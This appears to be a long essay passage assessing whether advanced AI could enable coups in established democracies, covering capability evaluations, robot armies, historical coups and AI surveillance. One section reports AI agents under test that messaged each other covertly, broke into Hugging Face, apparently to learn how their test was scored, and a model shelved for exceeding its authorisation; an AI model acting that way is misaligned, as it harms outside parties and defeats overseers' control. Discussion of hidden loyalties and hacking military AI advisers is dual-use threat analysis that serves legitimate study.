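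In METR's next round of results, published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who distinguishes AI's capability from its power, told reporters he was not surprised.

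Part of the explanation is that developers train AI by rewarding it for success, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can check whether a plotter's attack code works, but not whether a general will keep quiet or the public will believe a staged emergency. A sitting president may already be a good judge of such things, though, and would want AI for the hacking, the drafting and the quantity of work. AI's weak judgement is a bigger problem for a ruler who also hopes to replace his political advisers with it.

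Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. He bases this on data from inside the two companies. Between June and October, the length of the research tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If Naam is right, AI that surpasses human experts may take longer than the five to ten years Davidson and colleagues thought plausible. That would give governments more time to prepare, but it would not show that such AI is impossible. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not published figures of the same quality.

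None of these tests involves a robot, but four of the six routes in the table of premises depend on machines that can fight. An AI's skill at hacking or argument does not show that such machines exist. The 2026 results are more relevant to the executive coup and the military coup through a hacked adviser, the two routes that need no military robots.

### When AI exceeds its orders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but METR investigated and reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to work out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in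 on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

A plotter would have good reason to worry about systems like these. He needs them to keep his secret and act on his signal, and an agent that attacks an outside company in pursuit of its own goal could expose him. The risk grows with the number of agents. Suppose he uses 1,000 agents, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per day of giving the plot away. If the agents slip up independently, the chance of exposure within a month is about 95%. Using ten agents would cut the risk to about 3%, but he would lose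 the huge workforce that was supposed to replace his human helpers.

But a plotter would also worry that AI might refuse his orders, and the failures at OpenAI were failures of restraint. The lack of authorisation did not stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so their behaviour is no evidence that AI would refuse an illegal order. The incident may even encourage an executive who wants to hide a plot from his colleagues, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

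The reliability objection may also weaken with time. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI do exactly what its users ask, and if they succeed, that would remove the danger of agents departing from their instructions and exposing the plot. Better obedience alone would help a plotter as much as anyone else. Research on hidden loyalties is at an early stage and has not established whether auditors would reliably find one in a leading system.

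Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup might succeed for a time even if AI stays unreliable. Unreliability would therefore protect a country only if it deterred plotters beforehand. The attack on Hugging Face was an obvious failure, and a cautious plotter would take it as a warning. But someone who expects to lose office or go to prison may accept a risk that no company would accept in a product. He could also use AI for jobs in which mistakes do little harm, such as jamming communications for a few hours, and leave the delicate work to a handful of people.

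Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, and unreliable AI might well work for that long. Ruling for decades with machines in place of an army would be harder, because even a small yearly risk of serious failure adds up. If that risk were 5%, the chance of avoiding a serious failure for thirty years would be about 21%. Unreliability is therefore a stronger objection to the durability premise than to the claim that AI could help someone seize power.

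### Who has the best AI

The concentration premise looks doubtful if several rivals have similarly strong AI, because a plotter using one company's systems would face opponents using another's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The lead among closed models can change within weeks. On an index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on 7 September 2026, and by the end of the month a newer Anthropic model led with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of about 46 for its own open-weight model.

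This protects better against slow plots than fast ones. An executive who wants to pass a secret loyalty through several generations of AI, or to build an army of drones in private factories, probably needs much longer than three months, and by then auditors could have systems as good as those he started with. But someone who wants to hack an army's AI adviser in a single night can do it on the first day of his lead. Rapid spread also has a drawback here, because it gives strong hacking tools to more potential plotters as well as more defenders.

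Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, which a plotter inside a company would have first. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell, and that the recent acceleration in AI progress is visible only when these are counted.

Companies have restricted the strongest hacking tools even after announcing them. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing. The partners, which include Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. These restrictions keep the tools from most outsiders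 and give defenders a head start, but they do less to stop a plotter inside the company. Project Glasswing partly provides the sharing that Davidson and colleagues recommend, but Anthropic chooses the partners.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a political contest used the same persuasive AI, its maker could still tilt the result by deciding which positions it would argue for. A market with many users but only two or three suppliers therefore leaves a good deal of power with the suppliers. An opponent who depends on the plotter's own company for AI would struggle to resist him.

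### Whether AI research widens the lead

The competition objection also assumes that rivals will keep catching up. They might not if AI does much of the work of improving AI, because the company with the best systems would then also have the best researchers. Those systems would find better algorithms, which the company would use to improve its systems further.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked how strong this feedback would have to be to keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and reduced their model to a condition with three factors:

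return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They put the last at about 6.5. The middle factor then has to exceed about 0.15, which means each extra index point must make research at least 15% more productive.

If algorithms become 1% more efficient, AI gains about 0.065 index points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by about 1%, which in the long run makes algorithms about 1% more efficient again, so the gain just sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. AI had improved by 16 index points over the period, which works out at about 9% per point. At that rate,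 a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, and the effect fades unless the company keeps adding people and chips.

They think the engineers probably exaggerated, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the figure is rising. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle factor and describe the calculation as very rough. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow research, no matter how clever the AI researchers become.

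Cunningham and colleagues add that the acceleration might be confined to work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. This limit is less reassuring about coups than it sounds, because hacking is also work of that kind. A company could get far ahead at breaking into military systems while its AI remained mediocre at administration. The company might then be able to seize power in a country that it could not run without human help.

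Newer evidence suggests that the feedback is getting stronger. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, as measured by Anthropic's own index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain of that figure, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

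According to thezvi, a simple extrapolation from these results puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he says the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit a bottleneck. A doubling of speed does not show that Anthropic has passed the threshold in the model, because the company could still be relying on growth in staff and chips. Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and that AI still did only a minor part of the work fully autonomously.

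If a company that is four months ahead of another doubles its speed, its lead comes to equal eight months of progress at the old pace. If the follower also doubles its speed when it reaches the same stage, it stays four months behind, but during those four months the leader has a larger advantage than before. In Davidson's scenario, where three years of progress happen in four months, the advantage would be far larger. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power, but they do not derive this from their model.

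Outsiders might not notice such a gap opening. The technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the company's speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, cut most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than they ideally should.

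## The record of past coups and democratic breakdowns

People have attempted hundreds of coups, all without AI, and hardly any overthrew a rich, long-established democracy. A sceptic can therefore object that such countries have a proven defence. But that defence might fail against a coup with AI if it depended on human soldiers and the country had since replaced them.

### How often coups happen, and where

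Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Only about a dozen (2.6%) took place in Europe. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh counted 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. By his count, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, 80% of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt, as did 67% of those in Latin America and half of those in Asia.

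Coups have also become rarer. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* puts the rate at about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010. There were nine attempts between February 2021 and February 2022, and six succeeded. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh denied that these attempts had set one another off, though he thought they showed that the norm against coups was weakening. He attributed them to a recent history of successful coups, low economic development, and governments that were neither very democratic nor very authoritarian, according to PRI's *When putsch comes to shove* (2022). Long-established rich democracies have none of these features.

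The best-known figures on income and democratic breakdown come from Przeworski and Limongi's *Modernization* (1997), which covers 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. Among democracies with an annual income per person below $1,000, in 1985 dollars adjusted for purchasing power, about one in eight broke down each year. Between $1,000 and $2,000, about 6% did. No democracy broke down at an income above $6,055, the level in Argentina in 1975, a year before its army seized power, though Thailand's army has since overthrown an elected government at an income that was probably somewhat higher. Treisman (2023), in *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, found that breakdowns become rarer as democracies get older and richer, and that the collapse of one as old and rich as the United States would be extremely unusual.

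A record with no breakdowns doesn't prove that the risk is zero, even for the kind of coup that people have always staged. The democracies above Przeworski and Limongi's line had spent a combined total of a little over 700 years there. If the true risk of breakdown had been 0.4% a year, there would have been about a 6% chance of seeing no breakdown in that time, so the data can't firmly exclude a risk of that size. The true risk may be far lower, but 0.4% a year would add up to about 11% over thirty years for a single country.

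### Why soldiers back the likely winner

In Singh's account, an officer who learns that a coup has begun mainly wants to know which side will win. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on beliefs about them. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, describes the two theories that he rejects. One treats a coup as a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins. Singh replies that both sides want to rule an intact country, so they avoid heavy fighting, and the side that seems to be losing usually gives up. The other treats a coup as an election among the officers, but most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political views had little to do with which side they took.

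A simple calculation shows why officers' opinions of a coup may matter so little. Suppose an officer rates the harm of being on the losing side at 100 and the guilt of joining a coup at 10. If *p* is the chance that the plotters will win, his expected harm is 100*p* if he opposes them and 100(1 − *p*) + 10 if he joins them. Joining is the better choice for him once *p* exceeds 55%. Without the guilt, the threshold would be 50%, so mild disapproval hardly changes his behaviour. But if joining a coup troubled him as much as losing, it would never be the better choice. The calculation leaves out a third option, staying in barracks, which is often all the plotters need from him.

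Plotters therefore try to raise everyone's estimate of *p*. Singh calls this "making a fact", a phrase quoted in Australian Outlook's review. They seize the main broadcaster and announce that the army has already joined them, which works better than explaining their grievances. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book, in which the plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present supports the coup. Each commander sees that nobody objects and concludes that the others have agreed. Senior generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they can call such a meeting.

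This theory also explains why officers' expectations of one another's loyalty protect established democracies, because an officer there who considered joining a coup would put *p* close to zero. These expectations support each other and are hard to shift from outside. But if the theory is right, part of the protection is what officers believe about one another, and a plotter might not have to change anyone's principles if he or she could change those beliefs for a single night.

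Orbach doubts that ideology matters as little as Singh claims, noting that Singh's data begin in 1950 and that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. The officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 told colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but few believed it once they learned that Hitler had survived, because everyone knew how devoted the soldiers were to him. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied the city centre and had sympathisers among the generals until the emperor, whom the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to put them down. In the calculation, these loyalties kept *p* low whatever the plotters announced.

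Singh's advice about broadcasting is also out of date. During the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country by phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that nobody can now control all the channels of information. The old conditions would partly return if an army's officers all consulted the same AI adviser, because whoever controlled it would hold the equivalent of the only radio station. Davidson and colleagues add that plotters with far better hacking tools could break into military communications and fake signs that the coup had already succeeded.

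### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, a committee that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police, declared a state of emergency. It was holding President Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and it sent tanks into Moscow. On weapons alone it should have won, but it had failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for a general strike.

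According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's side won by using misinformation to persuade the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men without support and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey. They called off an assault on the parliament at the last moment, and by 21 August the coup had collapsed.

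The Soviet Union was not an established democracy, so the failed coup of 1991 adds little to the evidence that democracies resist coups. It is more useful as evidence of how coups fail. The plotters gave up while they still had far more force than their opponents, because they couldn't be sure their troops would obey them. A commander who knew his robots were loyal would not have had this doubt, and rumours of desertion would not have swayed him. He might still fear that someone had hacked the robots or that their training would fail in untested conditions, and an opponent could spread rumours about those problems instead.

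The large crowd outside the parliament in 1991 also helped deter an assault, at least partly because soldiers would have had to shoot people in it. Whether crowds could deter machines in the same way is a separate question about mass protest.

### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea is a harder case for the sceptic, because it was rich and had been a democracy for 37 years when its president attacked its parliament. Yoon Suk Yeol had won the presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point and faced a legislature that the opposition controlled. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, calls the attack a self-coup and traces the plans back to March 2024. Yoon had placed men from his old high school in important posts in the army, police and intelligence service. An appeal court later found that he ordered drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law.

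Late on 3 December, Yoon declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of working with North Korea. Special forces and military intelligence units secured the offices of the election commission and went to the National Assembly. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed himself hurrying to parliament and asked people to come and defend it. People came, and some physically blocked the soldiers from the main hall. The troops had been slow to arrive, which gave lawmakers time to get inside.

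Within three hours, 190 of the 300 members had voted to lift martial law and none had voted against, according to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*. Some of the 190 belonged to Yoon's party. Yoon withdrew the decree about six hours after announcing it. The constitution requires a majority of all members, or 151 votes, so the motion would have failed if the soldiers had kept out another 40.

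The soldiers behaved less well than the outcome suggests. GIGA reports that some refused orders or deliberately stalled, but significant parts of the deployed units obeyed Yoon. It concludes that he failed only because the opposition and the public resisted quickly, and that a less amateurish attempt might have made him an elected dictator. A sceptic can rightly count Seoul as a success for democratic institutions, but that success depended on a few hours of delay, partly caused by people who did not want to follow orders. A robot would carry out such orders without delay unless its developers had trained it to refuse or stall.

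Yoon's removal took much longer than the defence of parliament. The assembly impeached him on 14 December. Hundreds of Presidential Security Service agents guarded his residence when investigators first tried to arrest him, and the attempt failed. The police took him into custody on 15 January 2025. His guards could not have held out against the state forever, but they showed that a small armed force can delay enforcement of the law if it puts loyalty to one man above the law.

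### What the courts added

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court upholds impeachment of President Yoon* describes a unanimous 8–0 decision. Yoon argued that the opposition had paralysed his government, but the court replied that he should have used political means, according to OPB's *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law* (2025). The court also rejected his claim that he had sent the soldiers to keep order.

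Criminal courts then dealt with Yoon and his ministers:

| Defendant and case | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yoon, leading an insurrection | Life in prison (February 2026), under appeal |
| Yoon, resisting arrest and bypassing the cabinet | Seven years, final |
| Yoon, the drone flights | 30 years, cut to 23 on appeal |
| Han Duck-soo, prime minister | 23 years, later 15 |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister, insurrection | 30 years |

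The Supreme Court upheld Yoon's prison sentence in July 2026, making it final, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) and ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) report the reduced sentences for the drone flights and for Han. Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty in the insurrection appeal, and the ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

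These prison sentences should make the next president more careful, and they may encourage officials to refuse. In the justice minister's case, the appeal judges held that a man with his career must have known the decree was unconstitutional (quoted in ABC Color). In another case, the Seoul High Court held that officials need not follow unlawful instructions (The Korea Herald, *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*). That case was about a press secretary whom Yoon had told to spread false claims, but the principle applies much more widely.

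However, the courts could punish Yoon only because he had already lost. Chun Doo-hwan, who successfully seized power in South Korea in 1979, remained free until the 1990s and was sentenced in 1996. Some of Yoon's supporters hope for a pardon, which two other former presidents received after their convictions for corruption. A plotter who expected to win and keep power permanently would have little reason to fear a trial. Prison also deters only people, so if machines replace the officials whom the High Court had in mind, developers will have to build in the willingness to refuse.

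### A hundred robot units

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that a plotter would struggle if an army's AI systems were as varied as people. Davidson replied that the plotter might need only 10% of the systems, provided the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. In human coups, a small part of the army has often acted while the rest did nothing.

Suppose an army has 100 robot units of equal strength. Ten are secretly loyal to a plotter, and developers have trained the other 90 to stay where they are whenever the authorities disagree about the law. The plotter's ten units surround the parliament, the defence ministry and the president's residence. The president orders the army to stop them, but the plotter's allies announce that the president has broken the constitution. The 90 units therefore stay in their depots, and the plotter's ten win without a fight.

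In a human army, the 90 would be passive because their officers were unsure, and new information could change that. Yeltsin's speech and the vote in Seoul each gave waiting officers a reason to think the coup was failing. Robots trained to stay passive would not respond to such news unless their developers had provided for it. Their passivity could therefore be more dependable than that of people, which makes Davidson's reply stronger than the historical comparison suggests.

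Now suppose 20 of the 90 units would resist unlawful orders. If they only refuse such orders themselves, nothing changes, because the plotter never gives them any. To affect the result, they have to act against other units that are breaking the law.

| What the other 90 units do | Loyal to plotter | Passive | Defending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wait | 10 | 90 | 0 | Plotter unopposed |
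| 20 would refuse unlawful orders, but receive none | 10 | 90 | 0 | Plotter unopposed |
| 20 act against unlawful force | 10 | 70 | 20 | Plotter outnumbered two to one |

Singh rejected the idea of a coup as a battle because soldiers don't want to kill their compatriots. Robots need not share that reluctance, so a coup carried out with robots may be more like a battle, in which numbers matter. In a classic model of combat by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which every unit can fire on every enemy, a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers. The 20 defenders would have a strength of 400 against 100 for the plotter's 10 units, and would destroy them while losing about three of their own. But if the defenders arrived in five separate groups of four, each group would have a strength of 16, for a total of 80, and the plotter would win with four or five units left.

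The defenders must therefore recognise the coup quickly and act together. They need a trustworthy signal, such as a vote in parliament, which the plotter will try to block or forge. If he convinces them that the president is staging the coup, his force grows from ten units to 30. Giving machines a duty to intervene carries this risk, which makes a simple rule of inaction attractive to a cautious army. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, but they would still allow them to fight other AI systems inside its borders. Without that exception, the rule would keep the other 90 units in their depots while the plotter used his ten. Davidson and colleagues also propose a hard-wired remote off-switch, which could stop the ten without a battle if someone outside the plot held it.

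The chance that some military units resist a coup depends on whether they decide separately. Suppose each of 90 units has a 10% chance of resisting. If they decide separately, as human units do to some extent, about nine will resist on average, and the chance that none will is less than one in 10,000. If all 90 run the same AI model and behave alike, there is a 90% chance that none resists and a 10% chance that they all do. A plotter would much prefer the army of AI units, even though the average number of resisters is the same.

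### Coups by elected leaders

Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that mature democracies have been fairly robust against military coups but don't look nearly as robust against executive coups. An officer who sees tanks around the parliament can recognize a coup, but an elected leader who replaces judges or changes the electoral law may never ask soldiers for anything, and many of his steps may be legal.

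Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for about forty years when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. Chávez brought in a new constitution and later enlarged the supreme court and filled it with supporters. In April 2002 officers removed him in a military coup, but he returned to power within two days and later won re-election. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, lost control of the legislature in the 2015 election, and the supreme court then took away most of the legislature's powers. After the 2024 presidential election, the opposition published copies of tally sheets showing that its candidate had won by a wide margin, but Maduro claimed victory and the generals backed him.

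For years Chávez and Maduro needed little from the army except to be left alone, but once Maduro had lost an election he needed soldiers to stay in power. An executive coup may therefore still depend on soldiers at the end, which is when loyal robots would help a leader most. In January 2026 American forces captured Maduro, but his vice-president took over and much of the government stayed in place. It was easier for a foreign power to remove him than to restore what he had dismantled.

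Hungary took a different course in 2010, when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote but two-thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution alone. The party changed the electoral system, put allies on the constitutional court and other supervisory bodies, and helped friendly businessmen acquire much of the press. Hungary was by then well above Przeworski and Limongi's income line and had belonged to the European Union since 2004, but Fidesz still gradually removed checks on its power. No EU country has had a military coup in that time, however.

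In April 2026, Hungarian voters voted Fidesz out of power. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority, helped by the same electoral rules that had magnified Fidesz's majorities, and Orbán conceded. This is good evidence that democratic backsliding can be reversed even after sixteen years. It also counts against the idea that a leader with much better means of persuasion can always win elections, since Orbán had most of the media on his side and still lost badly.

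How far the result applies elsewhere depends on what Orbán had left in place. Officials still counted the votes honestly, opponents could still campaign, and he did not ask the police or the army to keep him in office. In the Forethought report's executive coup, the leader goes further. He has sole access to the best AI and eventually dissolves the legislature. Hungary is a reason to expect recovery while elections can still remove a government, but Venezuela in 2024 is the better guide to what may happen once a ruler is willing to ignore the count and has the support of his security forces.

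The Hungarian case also shows a weakness in the base rates, which count breakdowns but not partial losses of democracy or close calls like Yoon's failed attempt. Przeworski and Limongi classify a country as a democracy if parties compete in elections and the government can lose, and their main test is whether power has actually changed hands. By that standard, Hungary would probably count as a democracy throughout Orbán's sixteen years in power, and those years would be treated as further evidence that rich democracies survive.

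### When the proposed cause is new

The coup argument is about what happens once machines replace people, so the past safety record alone does not contradict it. Every attempt in these datasets involved an army of people, so no statistical method can use the data to estimate the effect of an army without people. Similarly, a century of fire records for brick houses helps an insurer price cover for another brick house, but helps little with a house made of a new material.

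The record still limits what defenders of the coup argument can claim. People have wrongly announced before that an invention had made the old patterns obsolete, as did the theorists of revolution whom Arendt discusses. A forecaster should start with the low historical rate and raise it only on specific evidence. Coups that leave human soldiers in place, such as the one through a hacked adviser, are much closer to past cases than a coup by robots, and Singh's findings are directly useful for understanding them.

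Suppose the risk of a successful coup in an established democracy has been 0.1% a year, or about 3% over thirty years. If military AI multiplied the yearly risk by ten, the thirty-year risk would be about 26%. If good safeguards held the multiplier to two, it would be about 6%. The history of coups helps to estimate the 0.1% but not the multiplier, which has to be estimated from other evidence, mainly how armies acquire AI systems and whose orders those systems follow.

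## Mass protest and AI surveillance

People who fail to stop a coup in its first hours can still resist the new ruler afterwards. Over the past century, unarmed movements have removed many well-armed rulers, and a sceptic may expect the same to happen to a ruler with AI. AI might prevent this by identifying organisers before a crowd gathers, or by replacing the soldiers and workers whose refusal to cooperate gave past protests their power. There is much more evidence about identifying organisers, because governments already use AI for surveillance.

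### How often resistance has worked

The best-known figures come from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to change a regime, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. A campaign had to be a continuous series of actions with recognisable leaders, so spontaneous riots did not count. The paper counts a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

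The first figure is probably too high. Historians seldom record movements that the police crush in their first weeks, and Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study. If historians had missed fifty early failures for every hundred nonviolent campaigns on the list, the true success rate would be about 35%. The gap matters here because a ruler would want to use AI surveillance to crush movements in their first weeks. The political scientist Alexei Anisin raised a similar objection in 2020, according to the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*. He added that the data omit violence by unarmed protesters.

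In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, campaigns after the Cold War did better than earlier ones, but the improvement did not last. Nonviolent campaigns between 2000 and 2013 did worse overall than those between 1945 and 1999, and they mobilised fewer people. Few police forces could automatically recognise faces in a crowd during those years, so AI surveillance can hardly explain the start of the decline.

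Activists often quote the "3.5% rule", which holds that no government has survived a movement that 3.5% of the population joined at its peak. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes it as a tendency, not a law. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, and Bahrain's 2011–2014 movement failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak.

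Bahrain is a difficult case for the argument that crowds could defeat a machine army. Saudi and other Gulf forces entered the country in March 2011 to help its king, and many of his own police came from abroad. Stephan and Chenoweth had already suggested that protesters may have less leverage over opponents who differ from them in language, religion or culture, and robots would have even less in common with protesters than foreign soldiers and police do.

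### What crowds need from soldiers and workers

Stephan and Chenoweth argue that violence against unarmed people often backfires. The ruler's supporters stop obeying him, more people join the protests, and foreign governments condemn him. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed as the violent ones. When security forces defected, meaning that they failed to carry out orders on a large scale, a campaign's chances of success more than quadrupled.

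Yet security forces defected in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without such defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials may have changed sides even where soldiers did not. They expected nonviolent methods to make defection by security forces more likely, but found no statistically significant effect.

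These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a robot army might reduce a protest movement's chance of success. If 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeed and 52% of those successes involve defections, about 28% of all the campaigns succeed with defections and 25% without. If robots caused every campaign that succeeded with defections to fail, the success rate would fall from 53% to 25%, about the rate for armed rebellion. The actual drop could be smaller, since some of those campaigns would have won without defections, or larger, since some rulers whose soldiers stayed loyal may have given up for fear that the soldiers would defect.

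A protest movement can also strike. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article in the *Georgetown Security Studies Review*, describes how Tunisia's labour union helped resist authoritarian rule, and argues that AI will weaken such resistance as it replaces workers. A strike hurts a ruler roughly in proportion to what the strikers produce. If half of all workers strike, output falls by about half when people do all the work, but by only about 10% when machines produce 80% of the output, unless the machines depend on the strikers' work.

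The substitution premise therefore concerns the same people civil resistance has relied on. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes a version of the premise based on conscience, which holds that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be, but an autocracy that ran on AI would have none. If the premise is true, the 53% figure is weak evidence of what would happen next.

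A massacre by robots may still outrage people and lead them to join the protests, and foreign governments may still help the protesters. Among campaigns that faced a crackdown, those with open support from a foreign state were more than three times as likely to succeed, although international sanctions had no effect. But robots might also cause less outrage. A frightened policeman may shoot into a crowd to save himself, whereas a ruler could order robots to hold their fire and accept losing a few of them.

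### Ten real threats in a million people

Most rulers would rather prevent a protest than disperse one. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI cannot reliably prevent protests because of what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who will cause trouble gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as dangerous. Lowering that threshold helps the police catch real opponents they would otherwise miss, but it also leads them to target more harmless people, whose treatment makes others angry.

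Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99% accurate. If this means that it correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else, it flags an average of 9.9 threats and about 10,000 other people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a real threat.

They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But the arithmetic depends on the error rate, which more processing power might reduce. The rarity of real threats determines only the break-even point. Most alarms will be false if the system wrongly flags harmless people at a rate higher than about one in 100,000, which is the share of real threats in the population. The table shows what happens as the rate falls towards that point, if the system still catches 99% of the threats.

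| Harmless people wrongly flagged | False alarms per million people | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a surveillance system works, because a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999% of these people and would catch nobody.

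Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a ruler with better AI would still have to choose a threshold. But better AI can reduce false alarms and missed threats at the same time, and if few errors of either kind remained, the choice would matter little.

He could also run a second check on everyone the first one flags, as doctors do when they screen for a rare disease. If the second check is also 99% accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it reduces the 10,000 false alarms to about 100, and a third such check leaves about one. Nearly all of the ten real threats are still on the list. Independence is hard to achieve, because two checks that read the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes. A check that used bank records or an interview would be more independent.

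Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that human checking is slow and creates a backlog. If each alarm takes an officer one working day, the half a million false alarms from a single scan of a country of 50 million would keep 2,000 officers busy for a year. But the coup argument assumes AI that can do this kind of work. The Forethought report's lowest estimate is a million copies of a human-level worker, more than enough to check half a million alarms in a day.

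The false-alarm objection is therefore strong against today's surveillance systems but much weaker against the AI that Davidson and colleagues describe. To use it against their argument, a critic has to show that some errors would remain however good the AI became.

### A ruler who does not mind mistakes

The dilemma also depends on the ruler wanting to avoid punishing the innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that he should, because false alarms build up grievances and teach people that obedience will not keep them safe. But in their own example obedience still protects people, since an active opponent has a 99% chance of being flagged and an obedient citizen has a 1% chance. Most alarms are false because opponents are rare, but deterrence depends on the difference between those two chances, which the rarity of opponents does not change.

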